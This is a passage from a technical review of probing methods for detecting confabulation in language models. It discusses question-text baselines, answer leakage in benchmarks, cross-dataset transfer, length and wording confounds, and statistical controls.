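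On ConfabQA, Llama's balanced margin is only +0.9, about what the choice of layer produces by itself. The date in the question already predicts nearly all of Llama's failures, so a probe can add little even if the hidden states are informative. Margins from different datasets are not directly comparable, because a small margin can mean either that the hidden states hold nothing useful or that the question alone is enough to predict the failures.

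Large margins over the baselines also need some caution because, as Kazei notes, a stronger text classifier would probably get more out of the questions. Given a film director's name, a language model can represent how famous the director is, which a count of commas and capital letters doesn't capture. A probe that tracked only how obscure a topic is in general could therefore beat all four baselines. Kadavath and colleagues had the same concern about their own models. A stricter control would be to fit a probe to a different model's states for the same questions and test whether it predicts Llama's errors equally well.

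### Datasets that give the label away

Question baselines do not control for cues in the answers. *PARALLAX* examines this problem and compares 22 detection methods on six datasets, using 12 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. It tests all 22 methods only on Llama-3.3-70B. For the other eleven models, it tests four methods on two of the datasets. In four of the six datasets (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions), the prompt already contains the text of the answers, both true and false. A detector may therefore respond to differences between these prepared texts even when the model is not uncertain about anything.

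As a control, the study uses a word-overlap score that needs no access to the model. The score is the cosine similarity between the TF-IDF word weights of the false answer and those of the reference answer. It is 1 if the weights are proportional and 0 if the answers share no words. The study flags any detector whose AUROC is within 0.05 of the control's.

The results below are AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. DRIFT is the study's own detector, a linear probe fitted to the differences between hidden states at four upper layers.

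| Dataset | Word overlap | Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | DRIFT | Lowest and highest of all methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.43–1.00 |
| Legal | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.44–0.97 |
| MedHallu | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.45–1.00 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.27–0.87 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.31–0.97 |
| RAGTruth | – | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.39–0.78 |

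The word-overlap control's score of 0.98 means that true and false answers in HaluEval differ visibly in wording, but it does not show that a detector used this difference. The control also has an unfair advantage because it takes the reference answer as an input, which is unavailable for a new question. A second experiment tested this more directly by running DRIFT on answers that the model itself had written to HaluEval questions, and AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. However, leaked answers do not help every detector, since Azaria and Mitchell's classifier scored only 0.54 on HaluEval even with the answers in the prompt.

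*PARALLAX* treats the other two datasets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, as collections of answers that a model gave freely and someone labelled afterwards. On HaluBench, DRIFT and Azaria and Mitchell's classifier each averaged 0.879 over the twelve models. Most methods that need no labels scored between 0.50 and 0.68 on Llama-3.3-70B, which is weak but not quite as close to chance as the paper reports. One of them, HalluShift, scored 0.31, which would become 0.69 if its scores were reversed.

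Whether the 0.879 says anything about confabulation depends on who wrote HaluBench's answers. If each model wrote its own, the probes detected that model's errors. If someone prepared the answers in advance, for instance by altering correct ones, the probes may only have separated two kinds of text. Several of the paper's own results point towards prepared answers:

- The paper puts word overlap at about 0.50 on freely generated answers, but its result for HaluBench is 0.77.
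- The sample contains exactly 250 passing and 250 failing answers, which free answering by twelve different models would hardly produce.
- On Llama-3.3-70B, the best method needed only 20 labelled answers to reach its full score, as one would expect if the cue were simple.
- Azaria and Mitchell's classifier scored 0.90 on Gemma-3-4b and 0.91 on Llama-3.3-70B, which is more than fifteen times as large. On TruthfulQA the same two models gave 0.63 and 0.75.

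This evidence is indirect, but it is enough that we shouldn't treat the 0.879 as proof that a probe can detect a model's own confabulations. That score belongs with the high scores that Lee and colleagues and Cho and colleagues got on supplied answers.

RAGTruth covers a related problem. A model answers a question from a source text, or summarises or describes the text, and human annotators mark whatever the source does not support. According to the summary of *PARALLAX*, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on this dataset, but the full results also include a 0.39 and a 0.78. The 0.78 comes from a probe trained on how much the hidden states vary across ten sampled answers, and the paper does not explain why it should be disregarded. RAGTruth's answers came from six older models, none of which is among the twelve in the study, so those twelve, including Llama-3.3-70B, were probably tested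 on text written by other models.

Other studies had reported much better results on RAGTruth. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) traced these results to the mix of tasks. One of RAGTruth's three tasks is to describe a business from structured data, and models make far more errors on it than on the other two. In the test set for Llama 2 7B, which has 150 responses per task, 123 of the business descriptions contained errors, compared with 52 of the answers to questions and 51 of the summaries. A rule that flags every business description and nothing else would catch 123 of the 226 faulty responses (54%) and correctly pass 197 of the 224 sound ones (88%). The AUROC of a yes-or-no detector is the average of these two rates, which here is 0.71.

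Published detectors barely improve on this rule. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier scored 0.70, semantic entropy probes 0.71, and ReDeEP, which measures how much a model relies on the supplied text versus its stored knowledge, 0.73. Within the three tasks, ReDeEP scored only 0.40, 0.58 and 0.64. The overall score can be higher than all three because most pairs of a faulty and a sound answer come from different tasks, and a detector can order many of these pairs correctly by recognising the task. The task is easy to recognise, as a linear probe that Dubanowska and colleagues fitted to the last layer's states picked out the prompts with structured data perfectly.

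This may also explain why Azaria and Mitchell's classifier scored 0.70 in one study and 0.46 in the other. *PARALLAX* describes its RAGTruth sample as news and question answering, so the sample may have excluded the business descriptions, which would also have removed the shortcut. The task mix doesn't fully explain the higher scores, though, since the linear probes that Dubanowska and colleagues fitted within single tasks still reached 0.64 to 0.69.

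### Moving a detector to another dataset

A baseline can only test for cues that somebody thought of. A more general control keeps the model and fitted detector fixed and changes the dataset, because shortcuts that depend on how one dataset was made should then stop working.

Kazei fitted correctness probes on ConfabQA, PopQA or TriviaQA and ran each one on the other two without refitting. He measured how far the accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the test set's most common label:

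| Model | Average margin, same dataset | Average margin, new dataset | Transfers that beat guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +18.9 | +15.2 | 5 of 6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +13.1 | −7.0 | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +8.7 | −1.2 | 3 of 6 |

Llama's probes kept about 81% of their margin over guessing. This margin is not measured against the question-text baselines, so it does not establish how much of the signal that transfers goes beyond the question text.

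The transfer to ConfabQA may also come largely from refusals. On that dataset, Llama gave 240 correct answers, about 500 refusals and only 44 wrong answers. A detector that recognised only refusals, but did so perfectly, would be 94.4% accurate. The probes trained on PopQA and TriviaQA scored 94.0% and 93.8%. Kazei's test without refusals covered only probes trained and tested on the same dataset. So the transferred probes may be detecting that the model is about to refuse, which would be of little use for finding its confident wrong answers. Transfers between the other datasets are harder to explain this way, particularly those to TriviaQA, where Llama refused only about a third of the questions.

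Accuracy may make Gemma's transfer failures look worse than they are. Its ConfabQA probe was right on only 38.3% of PopQA answers, while always guessing the more common label would have been right on 80.2%. As with Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, the scores may have ranked the answers reasonably well but fallen mostly on the wrong side of the cut-off. AUROC would show whether this happened, but Kazei reports the transfers in accuracy.

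*PARALLAX* reports AUROCs for DRIFT trained on one of its six datasets and tested on another, using Llama-3.3-70B. Most are close to 0.5. The paper attributes the failures to the divide between datasets with leaked answers and those with free ones, but the figures do not follow that divide. The best transfer, at 0.725, was from HaluEval to HaluBench, which are on opposite sides of the divide. A probe trained on RAGTruth scored only 0.307 on HaluBench, which is on the same side, so it tended to rank the answers in the wrong order. The transfer results also disagree with the main results when DRIFT is tested on the dataset it was trained on. They give 0.64 on HaluEval and 0.80 on HaluBench, while the main results give 0.96 and 0.91. The general pattern of poor transfer is therefore probably more reliable than any single value.

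Dubanowska and colleagues found the same pattern on Llama 2 7B. They trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on the model's answers to questions from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Five detectors, including a plain linear probe, scored between 0.48 and 0.55. The lost shortcut explains some of these low scores, since SQuAD has only one kind of task. But four detectors trained only on RAGTruth's question-answering task, which resembles SQuAD, still scored between 0.49 and 0.51. Even ReDeEP, which has no trained weights but a few settings to tune, depended on the dataset used for tuning. On Llama 3 8B, it scored 0.62 on a dataset called Dolly when the researchers tuned it there and 0.50 with the settings from RAGTruth.

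The labels changed along with the questions in this experiment. Human annotators marked anything in RAGTruth's answers that the source text did not support, whereas a language model graded the SQuAD answers against short reference answers. A detector could fail because errors are defined differently in the two sets, even if the hidden states represented each kind of error consistently.

In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) changed fewer things at once. They had six models answer TruthfulQA questions in English and in Arabic translation, and questions from HalluScore, a separate Arabic dataset. GPT-4o graded the answers for factual correctness. With training and testing on the same dataset, the best average AUROCs were 0.83 on English TruthfulQA and about 0.80 on each of the Arabic sets. Training in one language and testing in the other lowered every model's scores. The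 drop was smaller for Phi-4-mini and Aya, whose hidden states for the two languages overlap more, than for models built mainly for Arabic. Transfer between the two Arabic datasets depended on which one was used for training.

Alansari and colleagues conclude that the signals carry over for most models, but the design limits what can be inferred about hidden states. Their detector also uses attention and token probabilities, which may account for some of the transfer. The Arabic questions are translations of the English ones, so a detector that had learned which misconceptions mislead the models could remain useful in the other language. The transfers to HalluScore, which has different questions, are a better test of a general signal, and their results are less consistent.

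The successful transfers were between sets of short factual questions graded in similar ways, and the clearest failures came when the task or what counted as an error changed. A probe fitted to trivia may therefore still work on other trivia, but there is much less reason to trust it on summaries. Even between sets of factual questions, transfer failed for two of Kazei's three models.

### Proposed repairs

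Some repairs change the detector's input features. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared features under matched conditions in *From Signals to Transfer*, because earlier studies had often changed the features, training data and evaluation at once. Raw hidden states and attention features were hard to beat when training and test data came from the same source, but structured and compressed features held up better when the source changed. A plausible reason is that a probe with thousands of inputs can find many cues that work in only one dataset, and compression removes most of them along with some of the useful signal. But compression does not guarantee transfer. Kazei reduced the hidden states to 16 dimensions before fitting, and the Gemma and Qwen probes still failed.

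Srey and colleagues also trained probes on benchmarks and applied them to open-ended factual writing. The probes kept some of their ability to detect errors and were competitive with probes trained on a limited number of labels from the new setting. The researchers suggest starting with benchmark-trained probes and adapting them with data from the setting where they will be used.

Another option is to normalise the features. Alansari and colleagues noticed that token probabilities are systematically lower in Arabic than in English, so a detector trained on English would misread Arabic values. For transfers between languages, they rescaled each feature separately in the training and test sets so that both followed the same bell curve. This corrects a shift that affects all answers alike, such as the one that may have made Gemma's cut-off inaccurate. It needs a batch of answers from the new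 setting, but not their labels. It also assumes that errors are about equally common in both settings. If one set contains more errors, rescaling removes part of that difference.

The most direct repair is to take the question's contribution out of the answer's state. Suppose a hard question adds 5 to some reading, an easy one adds 1, and confabulation adds another 1:

| | Confabulated | Correct |
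|---|---|---|
| Hard question | 6 | 5 |
| Easy question | 2 | 1 |

Suppose a detector scores the correct answer 1 and the confabulated answer 2 on an easy question, and 5 and 6 on a hard one. AUROC is 3/4 because the correct answer to the hard question outranks the confabulated answer to the easy one. Subtracting the part of each score due to the question (1 for the easy question, 5 for the hard one) leaves 0 for both correct answers and 1 for both confabulated ones, which raises AUROC to 1. On a dataset where the model confabulates mostly on hard questions, the same subtraction could lower AUROC, because it removes question difficulty, a cue that happens to predict confabulation there. The correction should therefore be tested on a new dataset.

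In practice, a detector has to estimate how much the question contributes to the hidden state. Two methods in *PARALLAX* do this differently. One makes a corrupted copy of the answer by swapping a name, changing a number or flipping a negation, then subtracts the copy's hidden state from the original's. Both answers follow the same question, so its contribution should largely cancel. The corruption also provides the training signal, so the method needs no human labels. On Llama-3.3-70B, it scored between 0.51 and 0.57 on five of the six datasets and 0.68 on HaluBench.

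The other method subtracts the state just before the answer from the state just after it and trains a linear probe on the difference. It scored 0.66 on TruthfulQA, less than Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, and 0.57 on RAGTruth. On HaluBench and the remaining three datasets it scored between 0.97 and 1.00, but the paper discounts the results on those three because their prompts contain the answers. Neither method has a reported score for transfer to a new dataset, which would show whether the subtraction works. Even a perfect subtraction would remove only the question. The difference would still encode the words of the answer, and on most of these datasets those words alone predict the label fairly well.

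## Controls for the wording, length and confidence of the answer

Suppose a model answers one question with "I'm not sure, but it may have been Paul Newman" and another with "Paul Newman won." A reader can tell which answer is hedged, and so can a classifier that looks for phrases such as "I'm not sure". A probe on the hidden states over those words will do just as well, because a token's state encodes the token, but its score adds no information beyond the text. Any detector that reads states at the answer's own tokens, as DRIFT in *PARALLAX* does, has this problem. The problem is unavoidable for a finished answer, because "hedged" describes the wording. Hidden states can add information only if the detector reads them before the hedge appears, or if researchers first make the wording the same in both classes.

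### Words that give the class away

The simplest remedy is to read the state at the last token of the prompt, as Kazei does. Even that state contains some information about the wording, because the model uses it to choose its first word. Qwen3-1.7B begins nearly all its refusals with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". When Kazei converted the weights of his refusal probe into scores for vocabulary tokens, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as".

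A fair control for this probe is a rule that checks only the first token of the answer. In Kazei's sample of 30 refusals and 30 wrong answers to questions about matters after the cutoff, all the refusals and 3 of the wrong answers began with a typical refusal opener. The rule would have an AUROC of (1.00 + 0.90)/2 = 0.95 on this sample, about the same as the probe's 0.944 on the full set. The comparison is rough, because the samples differ and the list of openers comes from the same dataset, but it suggests that the probe's main benefit is not having to generate one token.

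Another remedy is to remove the hedge from the text. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) includes a prompt for having a language model extract phrases such as "probably" and "I'm fairly sure" while leaving the factual content alone. Researchers could adapt it for masking, but it excludes phrases that mention a date, so it would probably miss Qwen's usual opener. The hedge also has to be masked before the model processes the text, because the states of all later tokens depend on it, and leaving its tokens out of an average afterwards doesn't remove that influence. Researchers therefore have to run the edited answer through the model again, which gives them a probe on supplied text that may not carry over to answers the model writes itself.

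A stronger control would be to take questions that the model hedged on and questions that it confabulated on, write every answer in both the hedged and the confabulated style, and see whether the probe's score follows the original class or the new wording. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* applied this kind of design to the claim that models represent whether someone is testing them. When the researchers varied the prompts' format separately from their purpose, linear probes overwhelmingly followed the format. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes how this problem arises when each class comes from its own dataset, so that differences in vocabulary and formatting coincide perfectly with the label. The same would happen if all the hedged answers came from one set of questions and all the confabulated ones from another.

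A researcher can also match the wording up to the token where the detector reads the hidden state. "Paul Newman, I think" and "Paul Newman won" are identical up to and including "Newman", and the state at that token can't depend on later words. The two answers have to come from different questions, because the same prompt followed by the same words would produce identical states. The question-text baselines are therefore still needed.

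In longer answers, the text a probe reads often already states the conclusion. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, probed Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs every token through the same 48 layers four times. One task used logic puzzles that gave a few facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The model was supposed to end with a line marked as its final answer. In earlier versions of the study, the probe read the text up to that line, and Kirin called the test "strictly pre-answer". A later audit found that 871 of 1,557 answers (56%) had already stated the correct conclusion in the reasoning. On these, a probe could score well by checking a stated answer rather than predicting one.

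Kirin then moved the cutoff to the 48th token of reasoning and dropped every answer in which a pattern-matching program found a conclusion stated by that point. The program missed one format, which appeared in 15 of the 412 answers in the first test. Removing those 15 hardly changed the result.

### Length and the straight-line correction

Answer length can affect the labels as well as the features. Many studies label an answer wrong if its ROUGE-L score, which is based on the longest sequence of words it shares with a reference answer, is below 0.3. With "Rod Steiger" as the reference, "Rod Steiger won" scores 0.8. "Rod Steiger won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony" scores 0.27, so it is labelled wrong even though it is right.

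If correctness labels depend on answer length, a feature that rises with length will correlate with them whatever else it measures. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested this with effective rank, which can reach higher values in longer answers. On Mistral-7B's answers to questions from Google searches, effective rank had an AUROC of 0.925 with ROUGE labels and 0.678 when GPT-4o-mini graded the answers for meaning. In the same study, simple statistics of answer length performed about as well as more elaborate detectors. Token limits can also make the labels depend on length. When Kirin reran a set of school mathematics problems, 60.6% of answers were marked correct with a limit of 224 tokens. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the grading program could read were correct. Many of the answers originally marked wrong had been cut off by the token limit.

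The usual correction for length is a regression. The researcher fits a straight line that predicts the feature f from the number of tokens n and keeps the residual, the part that the line does not predict:

r = f − (a + b·n).

Frisch–Waugh–Lovell correction, named after a theorem about regression, leaves a residual that has no linear correlation with answer length. It does not remove a curved relation between the two.

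Suppose a feature equals log₂ n for every answer of n tokens, whatever the answer's class. Spectral entropy does this when the states of the n tokens extend equally in n directions. If two hedged answers have 8 and 16 tokens and two confabulated answers have 32 and 64, the best-fitting straight line for the feature is 3 + 0.05n.

| Class | Tokens | Feature | Line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
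| Hedged | 8 | 3 | 3.4 | −0.4 |
| Hedged | 16 | 4 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Confabulated | 32 | 5 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Confabulated | 64 | 6 | 6.2 | −0.2 |

The residual 0.4 is higher than the residuals of both hedged answers, and −0.2 is higher than one of them. Three of the four pairs are therefore ranked correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.75 even though the feature encodes only length. Regressing on log₂ n would leave residuals of zero and an AUROC of 0.5, but nobody knows the right curve for a real feature in advance.

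The correction can also remove a real effect. Suppose that the feature is 0 for both hedged answers and 1 for both confabulated ones, so it separates the classes perfectly. With the same four lengths, the residuals are −0.07 and −0.23 for the hedged answers and 0.46 and −0.17 for the confabulated ones. The AUROC is again 0.75, so a perfect detector gets the same corrected score as a pure measure of length. Fitting a different curve cannot distinguish the two, because every confabulated answer in the example is longer than every hedged one. Distinguishing them requires answers from both classes at the same lengths.

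*Persona Intensity Produces a Dose-Response Shift in KV-Cache Spectral Shape* shows that the form of the length correction can greatly change the results. The study gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters system prompts at five levels, from neutral to a fully developed persona. It then computed spectral features of the key-value cache, the vectors stored for each token so that later tokens can attend to it. After a straight-line correction for length, 9 of 16 comparisons between levels were significant after adjustment for multiple tests, and the largest difference was 2.83 standard deviations. When the researchers then gave each group its own slope for length, every AUROC fell below 0.55. They concluded that the effects came entirely from differences in how the features grew with length.

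The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. In the table above, separate lines for the two classes would pass through all four points and correctly leave no difference between the classes. But they would also leave no difference for a perfect detector, because a flat line at 0 and another at 1 fit its scores exactly. A correction that uses the class labels can remove a real difference between the classes, especially if each class gets its own intercept as well as its own slope. The collapse shows that the original effects were not secure, but it doesn't prove that length caused them. A working detector also couldn't apply this correction, because it would need to know the answer's class beforehand.

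One feature, the kurtosis of the singular values, held up in a later analysis of the same experiment. Kurtosis is high when a few values are extreme, and its change between prompt and answer rose steadily with the strength of the persona (rank correlation 0.67). The researchers regard this as a change of shape separate from verbosity. They found it only at the fourth stage of the analysis, after other features had failed, so it needs to be tested on new data.

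None of this retested confabulation, but it matters here because Edrington, Lyra and Watson used the straight-line correction on features of the same kind before reporting high AUROCs for confabulation. Their correction therefore can't rule out length as an explanation. The persona study does not show that length is the explanation, since a persona may change verbosity in ways that confabulation doesn't. Repeating the confabulation test on answers of matched length would test this.

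A looser alternative to exact matching is to compute the AUROC separately among answers of similar length, which requires no assumption about the curve. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) did this for outputs that were either grounded or hallucinated. Base rates ranged from 45% in the shortest quarter to 70% in the longest, so length carried some information about the label. The paper's detector still had an AUROC between 0.955 and 0.980 within each quarter. This is good evidence that length was not the main cue, although outputs in the longest quarter ranged from 174 to 854 characters, so length could still matter within it. The AUROC was 0.865 among the longest tenth, but that group had only 31 outputs, too few to tell whether the detector does worse on them.

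### Output confidence as a baseline

A model's probabilities for the tokens it wrote are a cheap alternative to hidden states. The standard summary is the mean log-probability,

(1/T) Σ log pₜ,

where pₜ is the probability of the t-th of T tokens. Perplexity is e raised to minus this number. Taking the mean removes a direct effect of length: if every token has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.35 at 10 tokens and 0.12 at 20. Kirin also includes the lowest log-probability of any token, which can pick out one doubtful name in a long answer.

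A probe should outperform a classifier that uses only the model's token probabilities. These probabilities are available without access to the layers, and the model computes them from its last hidden state, so a probe on that state may just be recovering them. Their strength as a baseline varies widely between models. In *The Illusion of Progress*, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, perplexity scored between 0.69 and 0.79 on three question sets for Llama 3.1 8B and between 0.50 and 0.63 for Mistral-7B. Effective rank scored lower than perplexity on all three sets with Llama and higher on all three with Mistral.

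Beating a weak confidence baseline is little evidence that a detector works. On Kazei's questions, Qwen3-1.7B gave its tokens an average probability of about 0.90 in correct answers and 0.86 in the rest, and the two groups overlapped heavily. The model's five most confident confabulations averaged about 0.95. Refusals also had high probabilities because their stock phrases are predictable. Token probability measures how predictable the wording is, which can be high even when the fact is wrong.

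Kirin's two tests compared a probe with baselines of different strength. In both, the probe read the first 48 tokens and predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct. The first test used about 600 puzzles and the second used 1,164 new ones, all from the two hardest levels.

| Test and baseline | Baseline AUROC | Hidden states | Both | Gain over baseline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
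| First, token confidence | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
| Second, token confidence | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| Second, confidence and question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |

The question features were the length of the prompt, the number of rule applications in the proof, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option was correct. Adding these to the baseline reduced the gain from the hidden states to about a third of its size. The interval for the remaining gain just includes zero, but this depends on how the code happens to break ties when dividing the questions into parts. When Kirin varied the tie-breaking, the interval excluded zero in 16 of 31 runs.

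Part of the fall from 0.153 to 0.053 comes from a change in method. For the combined probe in the first two rows, Kirin compressed 24,576 hidden-state numbers together with two confidence features. He had found in earlier data that this procedure left the surface features with almost no weight, which is why "both" equals "hidden states" in those rows. For the third row, he compressed only the hidden states and added the other features afterwards. Measuring what hidden states add to a baseline requires checking that the baseline features still count in the combined classifier.

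### Two answers to the same question

Question features control only for the kinds of difficulty that the researcher has measured. Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question holds the whole question fixed. The researcher samples several answers to each question, keeps the questions that produced both right and wrong answers, and counts how often the probe gives the right answer the better score.

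On the second set of puzzles, Kirin's probe ranked 74% of 73 such pairs correctly, with an interval from 64% to 83%. Token confidence and the question features together ranked 52% correctly. The first 48 tokens therefore contain information about the outcome beyond the puzzle's difficulty.

Much of what the probe detects is also in the visible text. A classifier on word counts from the same tokens ranked 75% of the pairs correctly, and DeBERTa, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read those tokens, ranked 72%. Both the probe and the word-count classifier seem to rely on signs that an answer will reach its conclusion early. In 78% of all 237 pairs from the second set, the wrong answer stated its conclusion earlier than the correct one. The probe ranked 76% of these pairs correctly, compared with 52% of the rest. Kirin ran this check after seeing the main result, so it is exploratory,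 but it means that length can matter even when a detector reads the same number of tokens from every answer. The probe may be detecting how soon the model will stop reasoning.

The effect has not yet appeared elsewhere. The probe correctly ranked 53% of 253 pairs on school mathematics problems and 57% of 102 pairs on a sister model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. Both intervals include 50%, but they also include values above 60%, so these tests don't rule out a modest signal.

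Same-question comparisons use only questions that the model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes not, so they leave out any error that the model repeats in every sample. This omission matters if confabulation is defined broadly. The method also can't test a probe that reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt, as Kazei's does, because both answers share that state and every comparison would be a tie.

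### Statistical errors that imitate a signal

An answer of 60 tokens supplies 60 hidden states, but they are not 60 independent cases. They share a prompt, and each depends on the tokens before it. If m tokens from one answer have an average correlation of ρ, then N tokens carry about as much information as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 15 prompts, 60 tokens each and ρ = 0.25, the 900 tokens are worth about 57. A test that treats them as 900 will underestimate its standard error by a factor of four.

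Korun (2026), in *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, used GPT-2-small to measure how much statistical significance is inflated by testing individual tokens instead of prompt averages. He used three groups of 15 prompts to provoke different kinds of error: nearly empty openings, ambiguous words and invented technical combinations. He repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds. Testing tokens inflated significance by a factor of 4 to 16. Two measures of how closely the last-layer states matched known clusters looked highly significant in most runs when he tested tokens, but each was significant in at most one of the 20 runs when he tested prompt averages. The study concerns types of error in a very small model and provides little evidence about hedging, but the same inflation can occur wherever researchers pool states from many tokens.

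Too few prompts can produce a false result even when the unit of analysis is right. In *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* (2026), Korun rescaled the hidden states and found that an entropy measure separated the same groups significantly in 90% of 20 runs. When he raised the number of prompts per group from 15 to 30, the figure fell to 5%, the rate expected by chance at the usual threshold. The 20 runs had all used the same prompts, with each new seed changing only the generated text, so their agreement showed only that the result was stable for those prompts. Testing a claim about confabulation in general requires new questions.

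A flexible probe can also find patterns in noise. Label shuffles like Kazei's measure this effect, but a single shuffle gives only one sample of the scores that chance produces. If k of N shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is (k + 1)/(N + 1), so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 shuffles.

Kirin's study shows why probes should be compared with a shuffled-label control as well as with the nominal chance level. In a separate task, probes had to pick the best of several finished answers, and random choice would have succeeded 28% of the time. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 33% and 42%, and Kirin has not found out why. One early-layer probe trained on real labels scored 40%, which was 12 points above chance but only 6 points above its own shuffled control. Each control used a single shuffle, so even the 6-point difference is uncertain.

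Shuffling the labels does not detect confounds, because it breaks the labels' link to everything, including length and wording. A probe that uses only length will still easily beat the same probe trained on shuffled labels.

### A checklist of controls

1. Choose a reading position before any hedge or stated conclusion, and read a sample of the texts up to that point by hand.
2. Fit a text classifier to the same words that the detector's states cover, alongside the question-text baselines.
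3. Make sure that neither the grading method nor the token limit turns long correct answers into errors.
4. Report the AUROC of length alone, then the detector's AUROC among answers of similar length.
5. Put token confidence and question difficulty in the baseline, and report what the hidden states add, with an interval.
6. Where the model gives both right and wrong answers to a question, compare them with each other.
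7. Split the data and compute intervals by question, never by token.
8. Compare the result with many label shuffles, then repeat the test on new questions.

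## Telling hedged answers from confabulated ones

Whether an answer is correct depends on the world as well as the model, so the model's hidden states don't necessarily encode it, although they may hold clues such as how familiar the topic is. For example, suppose a model with fixed weights is asked to name a country's finance minister the day before the minister is replaced and again the day after. Its hidden states and its answer are the same on both days, but the answer is right on the first day and wrong on the second.

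A refusal or hedge is part of what the model is about to write. Qwen3-1.7B opens nearly all its refusals with "As". The last-layer state at the end of the prompt determines the first token, so it must differ between refusals and answers that open in another way. Kazei uses this argument to explain why his probes add more to predictions from the question text when they separate refusals from wrong answers than when they predict correctness. But the argument covers only the first token. In "Paul Newman, I think", the hedge comes last, and the state before "Paul" need not contain it in a form that a linear probe can find.

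For the same reason, a result about refusals may not hold for hedged answers that still offer content. A detector trained to separate refusals from confabulated answers could classify a hedged guess as either.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A model could decline to answer when it doesn't recognise the name in the question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a mechanism in Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large fixed set. Each direction is called a feature, and it is active on a token when its weight there is above zero.

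The researchers asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they dropped the names in between. For each feature, they then computed

separation = share of known names on which it is active − share of unknown names on which it is active

at the last token of the name. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. (For features that mark unknown names, they reversed the subtraction.) To find features that work for every kind of name, they ranked each one by its lowest score across the four types. The best were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature is active on "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the invented "Wilson Brown" and "Turquoise Submarine".

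They then added these directions to the hidden states of the model's chat version as it processed 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question. Altering the weights so that the model could no longer write along that direction greatly reduced refusals. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. These results concern refusals, which the researchers identified by matching stock phrases.

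Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. According to Kazei's summary of their findings and those of Ferrando and colleagues, the model declines by default, and features for familiar entities suppress that tendency. On this account, a confabulation happens when a name is familiar enough to switch off the refusal but the model can't produce the requested fact. The Gemma experiments also fit an account in which unfamiliarity triggers refusals, rather than familiarity suppressing them, since the unknown-name direction had a much larger effect than the known-name one. On either account, the hidden state at a name should help predict whether the model will decline.

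Recognising a name is different from deciding how to respond to it. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025) gave the chat version of Llama 3 8B questions about real and invented entities in eight categories, including proteins, celebrities and medical conditions. They took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt in the 14th layer, reduced it to two dimensions and trained a classifier on it. When trained on seven categories, the classifier was right on 92.5% to 100% of the prompts in the eighth. Some classifiers trained on a single category transferred badly, and one trained only on medical questions was right on about 51% of the prompts in the other categories.

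This test labels prompts by whether the entity is real or invented, regardless of the model's reply. A classifier could be right every time and still not predict which invented entities the model will decline to describe and which it will make up facts about. Ardoin and colleagues argue that the classifier detects more than whether the entity is known. When they trained it on questions that need no knowledge of the entity, such as the last letter of "Marie Curie", it did little better than chance on the original prompts. That result suggests that the direction the classifier learns depends on the task, but it doesn't show whether the classifier can tell declined answers from made-up ones when the entity is invented.

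Their steering experiment comes closer, because a language model labelled each reply as either inventing information or admitting ignorance, and its labels matched human ones 95% of the time. The unmodified model listed headaches and numbness when asked about the early signs of "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", which doesn't exist. When the researchers pushed its states towards those for real entities, it replied that there is no such disorder. A direction found using celebrities also reduced confabulation in the other categories. Moderate pushes mostly left answers about real entities intact, but extreme ones made the model refuse to acknowledge real entities too. The replies that count as admitting ignorance are again refusals or corrections of a false premise, not hedged guesses.

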